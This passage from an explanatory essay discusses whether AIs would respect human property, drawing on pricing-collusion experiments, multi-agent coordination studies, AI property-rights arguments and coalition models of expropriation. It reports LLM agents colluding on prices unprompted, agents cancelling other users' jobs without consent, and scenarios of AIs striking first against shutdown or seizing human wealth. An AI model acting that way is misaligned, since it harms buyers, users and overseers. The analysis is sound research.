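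Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives reasons to doubt that coordination will be so easy. Even rational parties can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. They have private information, and may be unable to prove how strong they are without giving up an advantage. They also face commitment problems, because they can't bind their future selves to keep the deal. Assadi points out that sharing source code may not solve this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI that handed over its entire network might reveal little about its intentions. A jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, could fail if one side hid a back door in it or if a less sophisticated side couldn't inspect it properly.

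These are good reasons to think that AIs won't act as a single agent in everything. But Assadi accepts that they will probably coordinate better than modern humans do, and the Dinka could be at risk long before coordination became perfect, because the raiders need to be only about two-thirds confident and only one pair among the three peoples has to reach that level. The networks may also become less opaque. Filan notes that developers can record what a model was trained on and look at all of its neurons, and Assadi agrees that AI interpretability is already ahead of human neuroscience.

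The mechanisms described in the companion are forecasts, and it gives no example of two AIs that have verified each other's intentions. Hidden flaws might well wreck some alliances among AIs. They would be an even bigger problem for any treaty between AIs and humans, because the humans would be less able than the AIs to find them.

### Collusion without an agreement

Most of the evidence on existing systems comes from markets and office work, and it covers three different things. In tacit collusion, AIs keep up a pattern that benefits them at someone else's expense, without any agreement to do so. With a shared bias, they favor the same options without responding to one another. In a coordination failure, they would do better by working together but fail to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly reserves "collusion" for undesired cooperation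 and treats miscoordination and conflict as separate problems.

Tacit collusion first attracted attention in pricing. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple trial-and-error algorithms could learn to hold prices above the competitive level, though only after a long and costly training period. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a separate model set prices for each of two simulated firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each model, in everyday language, to maximise long-run profit. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. The models could communicate only through the prices they set.

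Fish and colleagues first ran the experiment with GPT-4, 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first simply repeated that profit was the goal, and profits were close to those of a monopolist. The second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and prices were lower. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

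To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted the GPT-4 runs from an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while notes about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, so one cut was likely to lead to another. High prices therefore persist because each side expects to lose if it departs from the pattern alone, which is much the same reason the border at the sand persists.

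This shifts the equilibrium at the expense of a third party, here the buyers, and such shifts can also create new boundaries. The agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which sold several different goods, divided the market among themselves. Two AIs managing herds in the Sobat valley might similarly learn that pushing into each other's land brings retaliation while pushing into Dinka land does not. They could then close in on the Dinka from both sides without exchanging a message, so a law against conspiracy would not apply.

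Agents that can talk to each other may explicitly agree to coordinate. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case that the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026. In a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents without being told to fix prices, and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked".

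Collusion may be easier to break than these results suggest. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pricing game with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and varied how much the competitors had in common. "Patient" agents were instructed to use a long time horizon, while "short-sighted" agents mainly pursued immediate profit.

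| Competitors | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full market data, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one adaptive trial-and-error algorithm | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one model about twice the size of the other | 21% |

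Differences in goals, information or type of algorithm weakened collusion, and so did having four or five competitors instead of two or three. A difference in size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A group of AIs might therefore divide up a valley even if some were much more capable than others. Diversity isn't a complete defence, since prices still stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues gave two competing agents different versions of the instructions.

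In all these experiments, an agent that misjudged its rival lost some profit and could try again in the next round. An AI could lose everything in a failed raid, so the same agents might be much more cautious about joining one. The experiments still show that AIs can coordinate at a third party's expense without trusting each other, as long as they can see what the others do and respond to it.

### A bias that needs no coordination

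AIs could also move a boundary without taking any notice of one another. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five language models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films. In each pair, both descriptions were of the same item, but a person had written one and a model the other. The models saw every pair in both orders, since some of them tended to pick whichever description came first. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. Here is how often each group preferred the descriptions that GPT-4 had written:

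| Item | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Only 13 people took part, so the human figures are rough, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Models and humans preferred the film summaries written by GPT-3.5 about equally often. But the gap between models and humans for products is very large, and better writing alone can't easily explain it, since the human readers mostly preferred the human-written versions.

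If AIs favoured their own kind, that would be a worrying sign of a future coalition. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested one version of this idea by reanalysing 21,828 valid choices by five models, all of which had both written and judged descriptions. The reanalysis checked whether each model had a special preference for its own text, after allowing for the fact that some models wrote more appealing descriptions than others. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to 4.6. The test would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points. The models seem to share a taste for a certain style, which is different from favouring their own copies.

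The Dinka could still lose land if AI models share a preference for model-written text. An AI land registry might settle disputes over strips of pasture by reading each side's written claim and, when the merits are equal, favor the model-written claim 70% of the time. If the Nuer used a model and the Dinka wrote their own claims, the Dinka would lose 70 of every 100 evenly balanced disputes instead of 50. Switching to a different company's registry wouldn't help much if its model had the same preference.

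The Dinka could fix this by having a model write their claims too, and almost any good model would work because the models share the same preference. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of such access a "gate tax" and worry about people who can't or won't pay it. A coalition whose members wanted Dinka land would be much harder to deal with, because better-written claims wouldn't change that goal.

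### When AIs fail to work together

AIs that serve different people often coordinate badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent worked for a different user with a single agent that served everyone. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in which users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a software release queue. Every scenario allowed sensible compromises.

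In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the budget was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of 4 took some action during a run, but only 10% in teams of 16 did. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%.

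Some agents also disregarded the boundaries between users. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. The group usually scored better in runs with such interference than in other runs of the same scenario. An AI that judged its conduct only by the group's total would therefore have had a reason to override individual claims.

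Simple changes prevented many of the coordination failures. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable work first, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the booking scenarios, agents often finalised an order before reading a message about what another user wanted. When a software check made them read their messages first, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. The agents were already able to work together, so today's failures are weak evidence that future AIs will be unable to form coalitions.

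A coordination failure can destroy a boundary that everyone was relying on, though it can't hand the Dinka's pasture to a group of conspirators. Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AI booking systems that make phantom restaurant reservations to improve their own users' chances. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. A reservation is a small conventional boundary around a table, and in this scenario it stops keeping the table for anyone, although no AI was aiming for that result and none gained from it.

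### One party or many?

Some people hope that powerful AIs will keep one another in check, because any AI that tried to seize too much would be opposed by all the others. How much protection this gives depends on how many independent parties there are, and the number of running AIs is a poor guide to that.

If Anyone Builds It treats any number of instances as a single AI if they all work towards the same end and don't seriously compete. That is a sensible way to count here, because an equilibrium depends on who would act against whom. Suppose ten AIs guard the valley, a raid needs at least six of them, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to join. If their decisions are independent, the chance that six or more are willing is about 1 in 6,800. If all ten are copies that always decide alike, they are effectively one party, and the chance is 1 in 10.

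*Worse Together* shows that copies of one model don't always behave as one party. The copies in each team neglected one another's messages and undid one another's work because each had its own user to serve. This is somewhat reassuring, but those copies were competing over their users' goals, and they might still share goals or flaws that matter only in other situations. Ten copies could bargain over grazing every day for years and then all make the same decision about a raid. Watching them bargain would not reveal this beforehand, just as testing single models did not reveal which names groups of them would settle on. A developer could also change every copy at once with an update.

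A balance among AIs is more convincing if the AIs come from different developers, have different goals and run on different kinds of algorithm. Five products with different names would provide little balance if they all ran on the same model. The results from Keppo and colleagues support having more, and more varied, competitors, but not the idea that a mixture of strong and weak AIs is enough.

But diversity can also weaken defence, which requires coordination too. In the valley, a lone raider loses only if the other two peoples join forces. AIs that can't understand or trust one another well enough to attack a boundary together may also fail to defend it. They might behave like the larger teams in *Worse Together*, where most agents never acted, and a single determined AI could then overcome the boundaries one at a time. The balance needs AIs that cooperate well enough to defend a boundary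 but not well enough to overturn it.

Defenders have an advantage because they already know where the line is and can respond when somebody crosses it, whereas raiders must agree in advance on a victim, a time and how to divide what they take. With three equal peoples, choosing the victim may be the hardest part, since each of them could be the one the other two pick. The choice might be much easier if two of the three were AIs and the third were human.

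## Would powerful AIs keep human property rights?

Suppose that two of the three peoples in the Sobat valley are AIs and the third is human. The humans own the southern pasture but have stopped herding, and they live on the rent the AIs pay to use the grass. They couldn't win a fight over the land and have no work to withhold, so only the convention keeps it theirs.

If AIs did nearly all the work, most people could end up living on income from land, shares and bonds. Economists call people who live this way rentiers. Their property would be the hardest test of a boundary that rests on convention, because the usual reasons for leaving a neighbour alone (he might fight back, or he might be useful) would no longer apply.

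### The fear of being next

Assadi argues that AIs would leave such people alone if the AIs owned property too. The argument has four steps:

1. Secure property solves a coordination problem. People know which house they can sleep in without going from door to door, and a restaurant owner has a reason to clean the floors because she will keep the profits.
2. Taking everything from one group makes other owners fear that they will be next. They also work and invest less, which leaves less for anyone to buy.
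3. AIs that earned wages and owned property would share that fear and suffer from that decline.
4. They would therefore spare human owners, even those who produce nothing.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of concern for Alaskans, but mainly because an economic catastrophe would follow once nobody trusted property rights.

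AIs wouldn't have to be friendly to respect human property rights. An AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and might expect to end up with more of them that way than by joining a risky revolt. AIs also wouldn't have to inherit a deep human attachment to property. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers make successful hunters share their kills, and sometimes murder those who refuse. He thinks large societies protect property because doing so is useful, and that it would be useful to AIs for the same reasons.

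In the AXRP interview, Assadi says he expects developers to succeed in training the first AIs to hand over most of their earnings willingly. Filan objects that developers who could do that could train AIs to do anything else they wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi agrees that property rights would be pointless if developers could count on such control forever. But he expects the values of later AIs to drift, and he wants them in place by then.

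A short calculation shows how strong the fear would have to be. Let s be the share of all property that humans own, and d the share of total wealth that a seizure would destroy through fighting, strikes and lost investment. Let n be the added chance that an AI that takes part will later lose everything in its turn. If the AIs divide the spoils in proportion to what they already own, each of them gains on average when

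(1 − d)(1 − n) > 1 − s.

Suppose humans own 20% of all wealth. If seizing that share would destroy nothing, AIs would gain from it unless n is above 20%. If it would destroy a tenth of all wealth, an n of just over 11% is enough to deter them. If humans own only 1%, a very small amount of fear or damage is enough. Assadi and his critics disagree mostly about how large n and d would be.

### Three ways to leave humans out

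Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon human property rights if they could easily move to another arrangement that kept their own property safe. He considers three such arrangements: rights for a single dominant AI, rights for only the best coordinators, and rights for AIs only.

A single AI that could overpower everyone and run the economy alone would have no reason to fear people or need their work. Whether one emerges depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth model this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, causing a software explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that r has recently been above 1. But past progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which a sudden software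 explosion would have to do without, so he puts the chance of one at 5–10%.

This possibility is a large part of the risk that Assadi thinks would remain under his proposal. He guesses that the chance of human extinction or something comparable would be about 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

Assadi expects that if progress is gradual, humans and AIs will work side by side for a long time because their strengths are so different. His examples from the end of 2025, such as models that could solve olympiad problems but not book a flight, quickly became outdated. A shorter period of working together would give AIs less time to organize their affairs around human property law.

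AIs with much better ways of making agreements might respect property among themselves and exclude anyone who couldn't take part in those agreements. But Assadi expects two parties that start out under the same property law to keep cooperating at whatever level the simpler one can understand. His example is Amazon, which doesn't take the stock of a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the man may never understand Amazon's contracts or software. People don't trade with ants, he says, because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he takes from the researcher Katja Grace.

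But the ice cream seller is also protected because Amazon has to obey courts and police that it doesn't control. His safety shows that a property system can protect a weak party as long as somebody enforces it against the strong one. If AIs also ran the courts and police, other AIs would have to do the enforcing.

AIs could also reserve property for AIs. Assadi doubts that they would choose this division, since there are many ways to divide the world into camps and most of them never lead to war. Alliances that mix humans and AIs seem to him at least as natural. He thinks the most likely way to unite AIs against humans is to deny AIs rights, because slave revolts have often targeted free people in general. In 1804, for instance, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, Haiti's first ruler after independence, ordered the killing of all the French in the country.

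### Safety through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have the right to own property and make contracts, but they rely on trade between humans and AIs instead of the fear of being next. They start from current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has every reason to shut it down or retrain it, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, humans first:

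| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1000 instead of the 3000 it would have had if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

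Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Peace is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, since neither side wants to be peaceful if it expects the other to strike. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights for AIs would help both sides expect peace.

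They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But discounting can rule out peace altogether. If each trade counts for only a fraction δ of the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a week, that means each side can discount the future by at most about 3% a year. If either side discounts it more than that, no number of trades is enough. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the trades do need to be large or frequent relative to what an attacker could seize.

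A known end date would undermine this cooperation, as Greif and Laitin warn about institutions in general. Once fewer than 1,667 useful trades remained, an AI would gain more by attacking than by continuing to trade, so each side would try to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that nobody knows when the trading will end.

Humans might stay useful for a long time, even if AIs became better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI with better uses for its computer chips might pay humans to look after its servers. This works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live, but it fails if the AI is short of energy. Keeping humans alive takes energy, and the AI might do better to take it all and let them starve.

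There is some evidence that economic ties make people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial also supports the third step of Assadi's argument, because a financial stake changed the participants' behaviour without any exchange of labour.

But Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would not keep humans safe once humans had nothing left to offer. They can explain why AIs would respect the boundaries of people who still do useful work, such as herding cattle. Assadi's argument has to work without trade in labour if it is to protect people who only collect rent.

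### Where would AIs draw the line?

In the companion to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect one another's property but not ours without inconsistency. If you saw a farmer taking eggs from his hen, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Likewise, an AI could watch another AI take human land without worrying about its own, particularly if the two could inspect each other's minds. In the calculation, n would then be close to zero.

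Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running over a board marked with the options. They predict that humans would soon hold almost all the power, though they don't claim to know how or when the arrangement would end. They expect human ownership of a world run by AIs to be similarly unstable.

The comparison with mice makes the loss of human property rights look more certain than it is. A baby who inherits a fortune can't understand or defend it, but she usually keeps it because guardians and courts look after it for her. Adults support these protections partly because they have children of their own. For humans to be protected in the same way, AIs would need some stake of their own in the rights of owners who can't defend themselves.

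In the AXRP interview, Filan suggests that AIs could protect everyone who does useful work and exclude everyone who doesn't. Assadi replies that any AI might eventually be among those excluded. Suppose weak, medium and strong AIs divide the work between them. As technology advances, the weak ones will probably become as useless as the humans, while still owning whatever they have saved. An AI that expects this has a good reason to oppose any rule that lets others take property from those who aren't useful.

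Filan then asks about AIs so easy to upgrade that they never become obsolete. Suppose they do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thinks that robbing the humans could frighten the weaker AIs into going on strike or demanding higher wages. Filan answers that the strong AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. That would make conquest more tempting than it is for Americans, who can't fill Alaska with copies of themselves. But Assadi points out that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs under threat could leave nothing worth capturing. Small, cheap models may also always be the best choice for simple jobs, so the strong AIs might have to rebuild the ones they destroyed.

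These replies give AIs a reason to oppose a rule against useless owners, but much less reason to oppose one against human owners. An AI may become obsolete but won't become human, so a rule that took property only from humans would leave obsolete AIs secure. Assadi's case therefore depends on AIs doubting that the rule would stay limited to humans. He cites the Lutheran pastor Martin Niemöller, who supported Hitler at first and became a dissident only when the regime began to target Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including some in his own congregation.

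People's treatment of pigs is a less encouraging precedent. Filan observes that humans could spare pigs to set an example for AIs that will one day be stronger than humans, but don't. Assadi grants this, but says most people have never thought about such AIs, whereas AIs will know that more powerful ones are coming. He also thinks it matters that animals don't respect anyone else's rights. Even so, he says the argument may be a reason for him to become vegetarian again.

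Filan also worries that the risk grows with the number of AIs. Even if no AI would find it rational to seize human property, each might have a 0.5% chance of taking some anyway. If 100 AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one takes some is 39%, and after that the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and hopes that AIs would police one another to protect the system. They would have to care enough about the precedent to spend resources enforcing it on behalf of humans.

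### What happened to weaker owners in the past

Both sides appeal to history. Alaska is only a thought experiment, and Filan points out that Alaskans are much like people in the other states, do useful work, and own a lot of guns. Humans living off income from their property would have much less in common with AIs.

Assadi's main evidence for a large d is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. Russia was also fighting a civil war after a world war, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the policy caused. The larger problem with the comparison is that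 the Bolsheviks attacked property in general and took it from people whose work the country needed. AIs that seized only the land of idle humans could leave every working farm and factory with its existing managers.

The abolition of slavery is a closer parallel in one respect. Abolition was right, and it ended a huge class of property, in the United States mostly without compensation, while the owners of houses and farms kept theirs. Assadi himself mentions slavery to explain that people would no longer own AIs under his proposal. So he expects that a society can end one kind of ownership without making every other owner feel threatened. This is possible when people see a clear difference between the two kinds, and AIs might see one between human property and their own.

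Assadi argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico, because that made the country easier to run. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the population of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and tax them instead. In both cases the conquerors had a use for the people they spared, which supports Salib and Goldstein's argument more than Assadi's.

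Tasmania is the clearest case of total expropriation that Assadi knows of. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and in his account its small population gradually lost much of its technology, although how much is disputed. The Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no authorities to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting and removed the survivors to a penal colony on another island, where they died out. A small population descended from Tasmanian women and European seal hunters remains.

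Assadi thinks AIs and humans would differ from Europeans and Tasmanians, who had an enormous gap in technology from the start and had never shared a system of property. Filan presumes that the gap between AIs and humans will eventually be just as large. Assadi replies that by then AIs and humans will have lived under the same property law for a long time. Assadi's argument therefore depends almost entirely on this shared history.

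The removal of the Cherokee is a harder case for him. In Assadi's telling, President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which might need only a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they had treaties with the United States. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and the government under Andrew Jackson took it and sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma.

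Assadi argues that this was irrational, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. He may be right, but neither the Cherokee's treaties nor the prospect of those costs saved them. The settlers also seem to have had little fear that disregarding Cherokee land rights would endanger their own farms, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to reason the same way. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational, would have taken most of the land.

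### Keeping the title and losing control

Humans could also lose most of their power without anyone stealing their property. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares a humanity that lives off its investments to the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. These aristocracies owned most of the capital and controlled the governments, so they seemed well placed to profit from industry, which needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries they had little or no influence, and in many countries they lost it without violence.

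Millidge gives several reasons. The best returns moved from land to factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms the old owners hadn't invested in. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could take nearly all the tenant's surplus as rent, but he couldn't tell what a factory would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do and have more say in how it runs. AIs managing companies for human shareholders would have a much greater advantage.

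Small losses of share compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they hold 37% of the total after 100 rounds and 5% after 300. If they lose half their share each round, they hold 3% after five. Humans could still become far richer than they are today, because the total would be growing so fast. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and expects the whole change to take decades or even centuries.

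As s falls, AIs have less to gain by taking what humans still own, which makes that property safer. But humans also lose the influence that might have stopped a seizure. Millidge would avoid the problem by not creating AIs that can trade, copy themselves and pursue long-term goals independently of humans. Assadi proposes nearly the opposite, which is to let AIs earn wages and own property. This would give AIs a stake in the system, but it would also help them overtake human owners. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property in any case, and thinks it better that they earn it.

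### Which AIs would have reason to fear?

Assadi's argument depends on at least one important AI concluding that if the humans were robbed, it would be robbed next. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, built a model that can be used to test when this conclusion is correct. Each party has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining parties' total power can expel everyone else and divide the wealth among its members in proportion to their power. Expelled parties never return. Nobody can make binding promises, so the winners may then expel one another.

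A group is stable if it contains no smaller group that is itself stable and strong enough to expel the rest. Two parties of unequal power are never stable together, because the stronger one has more than half the power and can expel the other. Three unequal parties are stable if none is stronger than the other two combined. As with the three pastures, fear of betrayal by a partner keeps any two from joining against the third. If several stable groups are strong enough to take over, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the largest shares.

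Here is what the model implies for some invented numbers:

| Humans' power | AIs' power | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 and 5 | Everyone |
| 0.5 | 4 and 5 | Only the AI with 5 |
| 0.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | The three AIs |
| 2 | 3, 4 and 5 | The humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 |

If humans have a power of 2 and face two AIs with powers of 4 and 5, the AIs could easily expel them together. The weaker AI refuses because the stronger one would expel it next. As Assadi describes, this fear protects humans even though they are the weakest party, because humans and the weaker AI have a combined power of 6, which outweighs the stronger AI's 5. If humans have only 0.5, the combined power is 4.5, and the stronger AI takes everything from both of them. The cut-off is a human power of 1, the gap between the two AIs.

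With a third AI in the valley, humans with 0.5 lose their land for another reason. AIs with 3, 4 and 5 form a stable group, since any two of them outweigh the third. Each AI can correctly conclude that it wouldn't be next, because the other two couldn't trust each other afterwards. The AIs don't need the humans to keep one another in check. The outcome changes if humans have more than 1. At 2, for instance, they join the AIs with 3 and 4, and the strongest AI loses its place.

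Making it harder to expel anyone doesn't necessarily help the humans. Suppose expelling someone takes more than two-thirds of the power instead of more than half, and that humans have 2 units of power and the AIs have 4 and 5. Together the AIs hold 9 of the 11 units, enough to expel the humans. The stronger AI then has 5 of the remaining 9, too little to expel the weaker one. The weaker AI can therefore join in safely, and the humans, who were safe under majority rule, lose everything. Acemoglu and colleagues show more generally that a stricter rule can stabilize small groups that would otherwise have fallen apart, and that these groups then break away from larger ones. AIs that could verify one another's promises might be in a similar position, since an AI that can trust its partner doesn't need humans as a counterweight.

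The model takes the amount of wealth as fixed, so it omits the strikes and lost investment that Assadi emphasises, which could change the result. If humans have a power of 0.5 and the AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5, dividing wealth in proportion to power would give humans 4% of it. The AIs would then do better to leave humans alone if expelling them would destroy more than 4% of all wealth, which is a low threshold. But human rentiers may own far more than their share of power. If they owned 30% of all wealth, the damage would have to exceed 30%. Humans would be in the most danger if they were both rich and weak, which would happen if their power declined faster than their wealth.

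The model also holds power fixed, whereas Millidge expects the human share of it to shrink. If human power slowly fell from 2 to 0.9, humans would drop below the cut-off and could suddenly lose property that had been safe for decades, even though no AI's goals had changed. Being useful is one way to stay above the cut-off, and being able to do damage is another. Assadi notes that insurgents often do great damage to much stronger opponents, and people who could do that would have some power even if they never worked again.

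The fear of being next therefore gives AIs a reason to protect a weak ally they might need against one another, but no reason to protect owners who make no difference to any contest. The table also treats humans as a single party, which they are not. If a few people commanded most of the AIs, those people would hold the AIs' power, and everyone else could be left with the 0.5.

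## Concentrated human power and the limits on rulers

A few people who commanded most of the AIs would be far stronger than everyone else, but rulers have always been stronger than any one of their subjects. Many still keep within limits, such as fixed terms of office, courts they don't control and taxes they can't raise alone.

Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, explain why limits on rulers are harder to enforce than ordinary contracts. If a merchant breaks a contract, the other side can go to court, but a ruler runs the courts and won't turn them against himself. Merchants can also punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him again. Most citizens can't do that to a ruler, because leaving the country is expensive. They have to rely on the threat that enough of them will rebel together.

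### Two groups and a ruler

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) modelled this threat as a coordination problem. A ruler faces two groups of citizens and can respect the rights of both or violate the rights of one. Each group then decides whether to resist or submit. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups take part.

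Suppose the Nuer and the Dinka now live under a single ruler, who may collect an agreed tax but may not seize cattle. The numbers here are this reference's own illustration. Each group's herd is worth 3 a year to it, and holding office is worth 2 a year to the ruler. A seizure costs the victims 2 and gives the ruler 1, since some of the cattle die on the way. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and the victims get their cattle back. If only one resists, it bears the cost and achieves nothing. Here is what happens after the ruler seizes Dinka cattle, with the Nuer's payoff first:

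| | Dinka resist | Dinka submit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuer resist | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Nuer submit | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |

The Nuer do better by submitting, whatever the Dinka do, because nobody has touched their herd. The Dinka expect this and submit too, so the ruler gets a payoff of 3. Weingast stresses that citizens find it hard to resolve such asymmetries by themselves.

The Nuer have a reason to help if the same situation recurs every year. Suppose everyone expects that if a group stands aside once, no one will help it later and the ruler will rob it every year. Standing aside saves the Nuer 1 now but loses them 2 in each later year, so they do better to join the resistance as long as each year counts for more than a third as much as the one before. A ruler who expects both groups to resist would get 0 from a seizure and 2 from leaving the cattle alone, so he leaves them alone.

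That pattern is an equilibrium, but so are several worse ones. If the Nuer never help the Dinka and everyone knows it, the ruler can take Dinka cattle every year, and neither group gains by resisting alone. An equilibrium with the Nuer as the permanent victims is just as stable. The groups could also defend a different line, for instance by resisting when the ruler takes cows but not when he takes calves.

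### What a constitution adds

A Dinka leader should resist only if he thinks the Nuer are more than 50% likely to join in. If the law lets the ruler take cattle "in an emergency", the Dinka leader may not know whether the Nuer regard this year's drought as one. A clear limit that everybody knows lets both groups act at the same moment. The constitution works as a focal point, much as the riverbed did, but here people converge on when to fight.

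Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often emerge from crises, with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 as a main example. This makes sense if the hard part of limiting a ruler is trusting other groups to resist, since in a crisis the groups may have just seen one another do it.

Leeson and Suarez draw three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution from this research. Its limits must be clear and public, both the ruler and the citizens who made the bargain must gain from it, and it must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. King John accepted Magna Carta in 1215 but disregarded its limits within 90 days, which brought back civil war. Leeson and Suarez find that this first version failed to meet the conditions, while the reissued charter, which took its final form in 1225, met all three and restrained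 the government.

The second condition implies that stricter limits on a ruler can be less likely to hold. If rebels force him to sign away nearly all his power, he has little to lose by breaking the agreement and fighting. Another charter illustrates the third condition. John confirmed it in 1201, and it let England's Jews hold land and move about freely, but Edward I expelled them in 1290. Leeson and Suarez argue that the charter failed because it served only one small community, so no group strong enough to defend it had a reason to.

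*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) applies the same reasoning to wrongdoing in general. It shows that a community can deter wrongs through collective punishment, without a central enforcer. Medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush came fairly close to this. People will join in a punishment only if they expect others to, so they need a shared classification of which acts are wrong. According to a summary on Econlib, an economics website, Hadfield and Weingast think law differs from other kinds of social order because an institution maintains this classification and everyone knows how it classifies acts.

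A court with no police of its own can therefore restrain a ruler, provided people treat its judgments as the signal to act. But a ruler could disable the court without closing it. He might set up rival courts, until nobody knew which court's judgments their neighbours were following. He could create the same confusion by burying each judgment under many plausible legal opinions, which language models have made very easy to produce.

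Well-written legal texts don't create the expectations they depend on. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) describes two decades of largely failed efforts to build the rule of law in poor countries and in countries in transition.

### The people a ruler needs

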